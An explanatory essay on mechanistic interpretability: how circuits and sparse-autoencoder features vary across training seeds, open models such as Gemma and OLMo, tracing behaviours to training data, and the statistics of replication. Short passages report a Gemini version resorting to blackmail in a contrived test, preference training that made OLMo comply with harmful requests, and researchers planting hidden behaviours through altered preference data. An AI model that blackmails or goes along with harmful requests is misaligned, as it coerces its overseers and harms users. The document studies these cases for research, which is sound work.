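Bali and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had compared the representations of attention heads across seeds in decoder-only transformers. Read broadly, this claim is wrong. Trott had compared heads across seeds of the decoder-only Pythia models five months earlier, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and Rivière and Trott had also done so. Bali and colleagues cite neither paper.

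They can fairly claim to have compared whole attention patterns for every head, in far more instances. The two approaches complement each other. Trott's score is tied to a function, so it has a clear meaning but covers only one kind of head. The stability score covers all heads, but a high value doesn't show what two heads have in common.

### Training a standard model with weight decay

Anyone training a new standard model should probably use weight decay. It did not visibly harm performance in these experiments and may make findings from one instance more likely to recur in another. It is also common practice, so using it would not make the model less typical of those researchers want to understand. The developers should publish the weight decay setting along with the seeds, because two suites with different settings could differ in how much their heads vary, even with the same design and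 data.

How reliably known mechanisms recur across training runs would be a better guide to the strength of weight decay than the stability score, since maximising that score might only produce more even attention. Researchers could already test this on the 8-layer models by counting the induction heads in the 50 Adam and 50 AdamW instances of the same design, removing them, and checking whether the number of heads and the effect of removing them vary less with weight decay.

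## Gemma and OLMo, larger models with two kinds of openness

An 8-layer model is cheap enough to train fifty times, but hardly anyone uses one outside research. Google's Gemma models and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are closer to the systems people use, and anyone can download their weights. Google also publishes sparse autoencoders for Gemma, and Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, code and checkpoints.

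### What Google and Ai2 release

Gemma 4, the latest version of Gemma, comes in five sizes. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, covers the four released in spring 2026, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the fifth in June. Google was still building on Gemma 4 in December, when *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported on a Gemma 4 model that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

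Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced OLMo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A month later, OLMo 3.1 added two 32B models, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for following instructions.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B, 31B | 7B, 32B |
| Licence | Google's own | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Published with the weights | sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer | model card and technical report | training data, code, checkpoints and logs |

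The table includes Gemma 3 because Google's interpretability tools lag behind its models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024) and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page still listed only those two. Researchers who want Google's own tools therefore have to study an older Gemma and accept its older licence, which The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* describes as more restrictive than Gemma 4's Apache licence.

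For most so-called open-source models, only the weights are public, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. OLMo 3 is one of the exceptions. Ai2 also released its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post by a member of the team. The independent European Open Source AI Index links to the base model's data and confirms that Ai2 documented how it used them.

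Outsiders could in principle repeat the training, but few could afford it. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, Ai2 made the Olmo 3.1 reasoning model by continuing one late stage of training for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, not far below the 136,070 that EleutherAI used to train all eight original Pythia models, although the GPUs may not be comparable.

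Cost is probably also why Google and Ai2 appear to have released only one pretraining run for each size of Gemma and OLMo. A study of OLMo 3 32B therefore has a sample size of one training run, as does a study of GPT-2 small. Among Ai2's models, DataDecide is still the best source of repeated runs.

### A small suite with an unusual design

Ai2's newest suite is smaller and takes much less compute to train. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents it as an updated version of Pythia. It has five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs, and the largest about a week on 128. Ai2 released one model per size, but a university group could train more instances of the smallest model itself. Ten more runs would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what one run of the largest takes.

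The drawback is that only a fifth of Olmicro's layers use ordinary attention. The rest are recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of earlier tokens, as Mamba and RWKV do. Researchers can still patch the residual stream, but they can look for induction heads only in the attention layers. Such hybrids may become more common. Ai2 (2026) released the 7B OLMo Hybrid in March, and it matched OLMo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. If other developers switch to hybrids, a standard model that is a plain transformer will be less typical of the models in use.

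### Memory at 2, 7 and 32 billion parameters

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per weight. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes each. A quantised version rounds them, often to half a byte. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also requires storing the gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages.

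| Parameters | Two bytes per weight | Half a byte per weight | Training with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 512 GB |

The estimate fits Google's claim, quoted in HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*, that the unquantised 26B and 31B models each fit on one 80 GB data-centre GPU. A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB can hold them only in quantised form. This is a drawback for interpretability because rounding changes every weight, so a circuit found in the full-precision model may work slightly differently in the quantised one.

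The sizes in Gemma's model names aren't always a reliable guide to how much memory a model needs. Gemma 26B A4B is a mixture of experts, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Each token passes through roughly 4 billion parameters, the "A4B" in the name, but all 26 billion have to be in memory. The E in E2B stands for "effective", so the 2B isn't a safe basis for a memory estimate either.

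Interpretability work also needs memory for activations. Suppose a 32B model has 64 layers with 40 heads each. Storing every head's attention pattern on a text of 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number takes 5 GB, and on 10,000 tokens it takes 512 GB. Sparse autoencoders also take up memory. An autoencoder with 65,536 features for a residual stream 4,000 numbers wide has about 524 million weights, which take 1 GB at two bytes each. Autoencoders for 40 layers would take 42 GB, more than the weights of many models they could be used on, so researchers usually load a few at a time.

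### Tracing a circuit with published dictionaries

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained sparse autoencoders and skip-transcoders on all layers of the five Gemma 3 sizes. A skip-transcoder predicts an MLP's output like an ordinary transcoder but adds a direct linear path from the input:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Sx + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The matrix S handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is linear in its input, leaving the features to describe the rest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* also offers cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. This makes multi-layer computations easier to follow.

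Suppose feature i in an early layer writes in the direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer reads from the direction eⱼ. Leaving aside normalisation, the direct contribution of i to the input of j at the same position is

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

A researcher can calculate this for every pair of active features and keep the pairs with large values. These pairs form a proposed circuit made of features, whereas the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is made of whole attention heads.

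In its announcement, Google DeepMind demonstrates the tools on a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, highlighting the words on which the feature is active. These include "Nigerian Prince" but also "spot a scam", a phrase more likely to appear in a warning than in a fraudulent email. The feature therefore seems to respond to the topic of scams, so its activity doesn't necessarily mean that the model has detected a fraud.

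The highlighted text shows when the feature is active. To find a circuit, the researcher would next look for the features that feed it. For example, if a feature for promises of money has strength 3 and a product dᵢ · eⱼ of 0.5, it contributes 1.5, while a feature for formal greetings might contribute 0.2. If the scam feature needs an input of at least 1, it becomes active with the money feature and stays at zero without it. The researcher should then remove the money feature from the model itself and check that the scam feature becomes inactive and the model's answer changes. Without this test, the circuit would describe only the transcoders, which approximate the model.

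Transcoders replace the MLPs, so they don't show why an attention head reads from one token rather than another. Another training run would also have produced a partly different set of features, as comparisons of autoencoders with different seeds have shown. Publishing one set at least lets different groups discuss the same features, as the catalogue of InceptionV1 neurons did, but it also means they all inherit the same errors.

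Gemma Scope 2 is easy to use. Its model card, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, shows how to load it with a few lines of code through the Python library SAELens. But nobody outside Google can find out which texts produced Gemma's scam feature, or when the feature appeared during training.

### Tracing a behaviour to training data

OLMo lets researchers ask where a behaviour came from. In one of the later stages of training, Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, training raises the margin

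m = log [p(c) / p₀(c)] − log [p(r) / p₀(r)]

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability before this stage. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, m rises from 0 to about 1.39. The formula contains nothing about why one answer is better, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

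Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the side effects of preference training in OLMo 3. According to Ai2, this training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested whether changes aimed at those pairs reduced the problem without losing the general improvement.

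Such pairs could easily arise by accident. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) explains that in half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from a 32B model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, the pair would train OLMo to comply, even though nobody had judged compliance better. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes corrections to the data, but for other problems, such as a bias towards long answers.

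The method also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, OLMo had become more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims that the method can predict such changes from the preference data before training begins. Both Goodfire and Ai2 have an interest in the method's success, so it would be good for other groups to repeat the work, which they can do because the data and checkpoints are public.

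Pretraining data are harder to search because there are so many more of them. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who wanted to know which texts taught OLMo 3 to reason about people. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected the answer to a test question. In the usual form,

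influence ≈ g_q · H⁻¹g_d

where g_q and g_d are lists showing how the error on the question and on the document would change with each weight. H corrects for how sharply the error curves. If a model had two weights and needed no correction, a question with g = (2, 1) and a document with g = (1, 1) would give an influence of 3. Adjusting the weights to predict that document would also help with the question. A document with g = (1, −2) would give 0.

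OLMo 3's pretraining collection has about 1.26 billion documents, so Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million, or 0.45%, from all 576 categories. Answering questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. But knowledge of social science drew on much the same kinds of documents as knowledge of natural science.

Influence estimates rely on approximations that may fail in large networks. Matlin and Chakraborty therefore trained the model further to "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, undoing their effect. Its score on social questions fell more than when it unlearned random literary documents. This is good evidence that the estimates identify the right documents within literature, but it doesn't test the comparison between categories in the same way.

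A simpler use of open training data is to check whether a model has already seen the test material. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can follow a story in which someone believes something false. It uses OLMo 2 for a case study because a search confirmed that the test stories weren't in the model's training data. With Gemma, researchers couldn't rule out that the model had memorised the answers.

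*The Model Organism Lottery* needed OLMo 2's original preference data as well as its checkpoints. The researchers planted behaviours, such as a tendency to mention Italian food, by changing 1% to 2.5% of the preference data and repeating that stage of training. This let them compare the resulting models with ones that learned the same behaviour later, through separate fine-tuning. With Gemma, they could only have done the separate fine-tuning.

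### Behaviours without an obvious source

Even with all the training data, a researcher may not find the cause of a behaviour. *How Language Models Learn Taste* follows OLMo 3 7B's preferences through training. When the model had to choose a sauce, it picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and 67% after DPO. Ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The model's favourite brands changed as well, but in 260,000 preference pairs the preferred answer named the brand in question only three times and the rejected answer once. The data may still favour these brands indirectly, in ways that a search for brand names won't find.

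In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a similar problem with Gemini, Google's closed model. A version with only supervised fine-tuning had two unwanted traits that other models lacked. It was confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They compared its training with OLMo's and concluded that both traits came largely from the teacher model, which wrote the example answers.

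For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the traits, but dropping the prompts didn't. The traits must therefore have had other sources in the data, which the replacement answers counteracted. A method that looks for individual bad examples could easily miss a cause like this, so tracing traits to their sources requires open data, but open data aren't always enough.

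### Which behaviours need a larger model?

Google DeepMind argues that Gemma Scope 2 matters for safety problems that "only arise in larger, modern LLMs". Very small models do lack some abilities. GPT-2 small can't add, for example, so researchers can't use it to study how models do addition.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scores around chance on MMLU. Ai2 also reports that the smallest Olmicro model, which is more than forty times smaller, answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. The questions may not be the same, but the Olmicro model was trained on far more data for its size, about 2,300 tokens per parameter compared with about 25 for Pythia 12B. A new small model can therefore be better for studying some abilities than an old large one.

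Average performance within one suite may be quite predictable. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points. That model scored 56.5, compared with 27.4 for the smallest. An average over many tests can rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly, and it contains no information about circuits.

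The blackmail result is a reason to be careful about attributing a behaviour to model size. If the behaviour came from the teacher's answers, a smaller model trained on the same answers might show it too. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B and 32B on the same examples could test this.

### Do circuits recur at other sizes?

The best evidence concerns induction heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for them in a copy of GPT-2 small, three Pythia models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. He gave the models random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then occurs again, so an induction head should attend to B. A head's selectivity is

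attention to B / attention expected if spread evenly

Attention spread evenly over 256 tokens would give each token about 0.4%. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if its selectivity was at least 50, meaning it gave B at least about 20% of its attention. He then removed these heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads from the same layers. In every model, a small group of heads, usually three to six, mattered far more than the random ones.

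However, the 1B models had baseline scores of only 1% to 5% on the task, which for OLMo 1B would be about 20 of 2,000 sequences. Removing the circuit can't lower scores like these by much. Xu also used ordinary web text as a check, and success there would be more convincing.

Xu's other claim about size is even weaker. He states in his abstract that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. But a related measure gave 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE, and he accepts that the claim holds only within a model family and a range of sizes.

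The circuit's function is much more consistent across training runs than its location. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and each resulting model used different heads. In one of them, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect.

For more complicated tasks, a model's family seems to matter more than its size. The Pythia models seem to share a circuit for indirect object identification that differs from GPT-2's, and Xu also reports that different families rely on different attention patterns for the same task. A small member of a family may therefore be a better guide to a large member than an equally small model from another family, which is a reason to choose a suite with several sizes. However, Xu's largest dense model has only 1 billion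 parameters. It is an open question whether the pattern continues to 32 billion, and OLMo 3 has only two sizes to test it on.

### Small models and engineering goals

Critics of a small standard model can accept that some circuits recur and still object that studying them is the wrong priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes practical aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, editing their mechanisms and predicting what they will do in new situations. These aims concern the systems that people use. Researchers could spend years completing their account of GPT-2 small without getting any closer to a monitor for a current model.

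Engels and Nanda's study is a good example of the alternative. Nanda is interested in circuits, having also worked on Gemma Scope 2 and trained the toy models described earlier. But he and Engels started from unwanted behaviour in Gemini and looked for its cause by changing the training data and measuring what the model did. They found a likely cause and a remedy that worked on two of the three traits they studied. OLMo was useful to them because its training is public, and the main result did not rely on its internal circuits.

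Gemma and OLMo don't fully answer the objection either, because the most capable systems are closed. Google describes Gemma 4 as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, so it is a reasonable stand-in for Gemini, but it is still a different network. OLMo's developers are aware of the gap between open and closed models, and the Interconnects post argues that fully open models have to compete with current ones, not just replicate models that are 6 to 12 months old.

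The main argument for small models is that researchers can check whether they understand them. *Open Problems* defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. When the account of the indirect object circuit did not cover sentences with an extra "Mary", researchers could trace the problem to particular attention heads because GPT-2 small has only 144. A similar gap in an explanation of a 32B model would be much harder to notice, and a monitor built on that explanation might fail without warning. Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make complete explanations possible.

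Small models can also reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for. *Open Problems* gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. People would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. The transformer used a Fourier transform, which amounts to treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can do this with sines and cosines, using the identity

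cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and never has to subtract 12. Someone who searched the network for the human method would have found nothing.

This is a good reason to keep studying small models, but a much weaker reason to make one the field's main object of study. Critics could fairly ask for a case in which a mechanism from a toy model, such as induction heads, led to a better monitor or a safer model. Goodfire and the Google DeepMind team achieved their recent successes with OLMo and Gemini by studying training data instead, and they worked on models that people use.

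## How many instances a claim needs

A circuit that researchers find in one small model may be missing from the next model trained the same way. The number of training runs they need to examine depends on what they want to claim. "GPT-2 small contains name movers" is about a single network. "Training GPT-2 small on web text usually produces name movers" is about a recipe (a model design, a dataset and training settings). "Weight decay makes name movers more common" compares two recipes.

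### That a circuit exists

One instance is enough to show that a network contains a circuit, because the claim covers only that network. More prompts and stricter interventions would strengthen the evidence, but more instances would not. One instance can also disprove a general claim, as a well-trained transformer without induction heads would disprove the claim that all transformers have them.

### That a recipe usually produces it

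Let p be the probability that a training run with a given recipe produces the circuit. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them produce it is pⁿ. Researchers who find the circuit in every instance can rule out values of p so low that this result would have been a fluke. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the lowest value they can't rule out is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 0.05^(1/n)

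If all five instances contain the circuit, the 95% lower bound on p, the probability that a run of the recipe produces the circuit, is 0.55. At that value, five successes out of five would happen 5% of the time. The true p may well be much higher, but five instances are too few to establish that. When one of n instances lacks the circuit, the bound is the value of p that solves npⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) + pⁿ = 0.05.

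| Instances | 95% lower bound if all have the circuit | 95% lower bound if one lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | – |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

If "usually" means more than half the time, the claim needs at least five instances, because four successes out of four give a lower bound of only 0.47. All five must succeed, but a sample of ten can include one failure. To show that a recipe produces a circuit at least 90% of the time, researchers would need 29 successes out of 29.

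These figures assume that the researchers decided what counts as the circuit before they saw the results. All five of He and colleagues' copies of GPT-2 small needed two heads at the looser threshold, which gives a bound of 0.55 for "two heads are enough", but some needed three at the stricter one. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing both results could report whichever looked more regular.

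The bound also applies only to the kind of run that the researchers counted. If they leave out the two outliers among Pythia's ten 410M models and the claim holds in all eight of the others, the bound is 0.69 for runs that go well. Three of Oskin's eight runs failed, so a claim about successful runs could be a poor guide to the next run with his recipe.

### That two recipes differ

Suppose a researcher removes the induction heads from three models trained with Adam and three trained with AdamW. Accuracy on a copying task falls by 41, 44 and 46 points in the Adam models and by 52, 55 and 57 points in the AdamW models. The two groups don't overlap, which looks convincing.

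A permutation test calculates how often a gap this large would arise if the optimiser made no difference. In that case, any three of the six models could equally well have been labelled AdamW, which gives 20 possible labellings. Only the actual labelling and the one that swaps the two labels give a gap of 11 points or more between the averages, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest two-sided p-value the test can give with three instances on each side, however far apart the groups are.

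| Instances per recipe | Possible labellings | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A t-test on the same six numbers gives a p-value of about 0.006. That value depends on the assumption that each recipe's results follow a bell curve, and three numbers are far too few to check that. DataDecide has three fully trained 1B models for each dataset, so using it to compare circuits between two particular datasets requires either such an assumption or evidence pooled from many datasets.

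With five instances per recipe, a difference can be statistically significant even if the two recipes' scores overlap slightly. A test that uses ranks instead of averages compares each of the five models from one recipe with each of the five from the other, which makes 25 comparisons. If two of those comparisons go against the overall trend, p is 0.03, and a third raises it to 0.06.

Sometimes each modified model starts from one of the ordinary models, as in Sellam and colleagues' work on gender bias. A permutation test can then swap labels only within each pair, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible labellings. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, with five pairs and 2/64, or about 0.03, with six. Stanford's five GPT-2 small models are therefore one too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

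A comparison with a single network is weaker still. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while He and colleagues' five other models needed two each. If all six had come from the same training recipe and one differed from the rest, it would have been GPT-2 small one time in six, so the difference is poor evidence that OpenAI's recipe matters.

### Why heads and prompts don't replace instances

A researcher with three instances of a 12-layer model has 432 attention heads to measure, and it is tempting to treat these as a sample of 432. But heads in the same network developed together, from the same initial weights and the same sequence of text. If something unusual happened in that run, it may have affected many of them. A standard formula for the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth is

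effective sample size = SH / (1 + (H − 1)ρ)

where S is the number of instances, H is the number of heads in each, and ρ is the correlation between heads in the same instance. If ρ is 0.2, the 432 heads are worth about 15 independent ones. Models with 1,000 heads each would still give only about 15, because the formula can't exceed S/ρ. Six instances with 144 heads each would give 29.

A test that ignores this correlation can produce a tiny p-value when comparing three instances with three others, even though the permutation test can't go below 0.10. Treating checkpoints as independent causes the same problem. Pythia's 154 checkpoints of one run show its training in detail, but they all belong to a single instance.

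Extra prompts can't replace instances either, as the multi-bootstrap example showed. For a claim about how often a training recipe produces a circuit, each network counts as one yes-or-no observation, however many prompts the researcher tests it on.

### Results that split into two groups

An average over instances is most useful when the instances cluster around it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that instances sometimes form two clusters instead. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between.

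The average accuracy of such a recipe is

average = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of runs that succeed, a is the average accuracy of those runs, and b is the average accuracy of the failures. Suppose half the runs of one recipe score 90% and the rest score zero, while three quarters of the runs of another score 60% and the rest zero. Both recipes average 45%, a score that no run of either recipe gets. The first is better for someone who can train several models and keep the best, and the second for someone who can afford only one.

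Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of change as they made the models wider or deeper. The share of successful runs rose gradually, and the accuracy of those runs mostly did too, but the most common result jumped from low to high. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen that jump and concluded that the ability appears at a certain size, although some runs had already learned it at much smaller sizes. On a second task, counting, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the models grew because the larger models succeeded less often. The average accuracy of the successful runs did not fall.

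The runs also formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the models' largest error on any one token of the correct answer, a measure that varies continuously. They added this measure because accuracy counts an answer with a single wrong digit as a complete failure, which could itself create two groups.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Training many from scratch would have been too expensive, so researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, and trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions, with questions making up 10%. Some models ended with an accuracy near zero, and the others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models stayed near zero, and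 when they made up more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

The split at 10% mainly separates models that learned to answer with a valid letter from those that didn't, so it reflects answer format more than knowledge. The 80 runs also shared most of their initial weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether independent training runs would split more or less often.

A researcher with few instances can easily miss a second group. If one run in five fails, a researcher will see no failures 33% of the time with five instances, 11% with ten and 0.4% with 25. Split results also make small comparisons unreliable. If two identical recipes each succeed half the time, and each has three instances, their numbers of successes will differ by two or more in 22% of comparisons. Publishing the result for every instance is therefore better than publishing an average with an error bar.

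Circuits may split in the same way across training runs. Xu trained a small eight-layer model six times to recall a code word. The heads that stood out were in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. One case in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64% of runs, so the experiment shows that the first-layer arrangement can occur but gives little information about how often it does.

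The two arrangements may not even be as different as they look. In one of the five models, removing the late heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing four heads from its first layer, those with the same numbers as the important heads in the unusual model, lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these four heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same four to matter in both. The random control for this model removed heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four heads from the first layer might have lowered accuracy as much.

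### Variation in the tool

Many interpretability tools involve randomness, so two analyses of the same network can differ. Drori's circuit search, for example, found different circuits in one network when it started from different points. If researchers apply such a tool only once to each instance, they can't tell whether a difference between instances comes from the models or from the tool.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, measures this for sparse autoencoders while keeping the model fixed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' initial weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize overall similarity, once using the directions the features read from and once using the directions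 they write to. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The result was the 42% overlap mentioned earlier. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

Adding more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So the network may represent a feature even when it is missing from an autoencoder.

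The agreement depends strongly on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares autoencoders with different seeds on one of Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector:

| Features in each autoencoder | Matched features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The falling share of features that recur makes large dictionaries look worse than they are, because the number that recur keeps rising. The paper proposes that a language model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. It reports that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a counterpart in every larger one, up to 131,072. The common features may therefore be reliable even if the rare ones are not. But this evidence comes from embedding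 models, so researchers still need to test the idea on the residual stream.

At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into categories. They retrained it with five seeds, and on average 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched between two runs. They also averaged the activations over each sentence, which removes much of the detail that larger autoencoders try to capture. A small autoencoder can therefore give stable results, but only for broad categories.

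Shared random choices can make a tool look more consistent than it is. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it had initialised every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Researchers can run the tool several times on each instance to separate variation in the tool from variation between instances. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same network share 42% of their features, and two trained on different networks share 38%. Most of the disagreement would then come from the autoencoders, and differences between the networks would have to explain only four percentage points. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder on each network might wrongly report that 62% of features are specific to one training run.

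For numerical scores, researchers can subtract the tool's variance from the total variance between instances. In Sellam and colleagues' study of gender bias, removing the classifiers' share leaves a standard deviation of √(0.11² − 0.05²), or about 0.10, for the language models themselves. Extra runs of a tool usually take far less compute than extra training runs, so they are a good way to estimate the tool's variance.

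### Random controls need repeats as well

Xu found that a single draw of random heads can be a misleading control. Pythia 1B solved 4.05% of the copying problems when intact and 36.05% with one random set of heads removed, as if those heads had been suppressing an ability. Eight more random sets from the same layers averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu looked for heads that might explain the first result and found no consistent cause. In OLMo 1B, removing any of the random sets left accuracy close to its usual 1%.

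Xu recommends at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Five sets are enough to reveal an unusual draw, but not always enough to show that a circuit differs from a random set. If it didn't differ, its effect would still be the largest of the six one time in six. Reducing this chance to 5% requires 19 random sets. There is little reason to stop at one, since each additional set requires only another evaluation of the same model.

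### Whether the seed is the right thing to vary

The calculations about recipes so far treat the seed as the only thing that changes between runs. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to varying only the seed when comparing neural network designs. Each design gives a family of models, trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and varying only the seed covers "a small biased slice of the family". If the chosen settings suit one design better than another, more seeds will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. He recommends varying all the settings, except in the unusual case where the seed is the only one.

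To see how common the problem was, Bethard read 85 papers on language processing that mentioned random seeds and neural networks. He judged the use of seeds risky in 48 of them. Half of those used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared models by varying only the seed. He acknowledges that the sample is illustrative.

The objection applies only to broad claims. Bethard himself considers it safe to use seeds to measure how sensitive a training procedure is to the seed. Someone who claims that Pythia's recipe for the 160M model usually produces a certain circuit should vary only the seed. But if the claim is about transformers of that size in general, ten Pythia models sample only a small part of the population. In Bali and colleagues' experiments, weight decay changed how similar attention heads were between runs, so at least one ordinary training setting probably matters.

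The strongest evidence for Bethard's point comes from models with deliberately planted behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers planted three harmless behaviours in small OLMo and Gemma models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Then they tested how well four interpretability methods revealed the planted behaviours.

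The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. An activation oracle, an interpretability method that trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in directly trained models. It did so 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the behaviour by imitating those models' answers. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability method. The training data mattered even when the behaviour was the same. Models that learned about submarines from artificially generated examples were generally harder to interpret than models trained on existing text.

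The seed mattered much less. When the researchers repeated the training with three different data orders, the scores hardly changed. Error bars based on those three runs would have been narrow and would not have shown that another training method could produce a very different score. However, the researchers tried this only for the cake behaviour, which their methods rarely detected, so the scores were all near zero and couldn't vary much. The runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they are no evidence that seeds matter little in pretraining.

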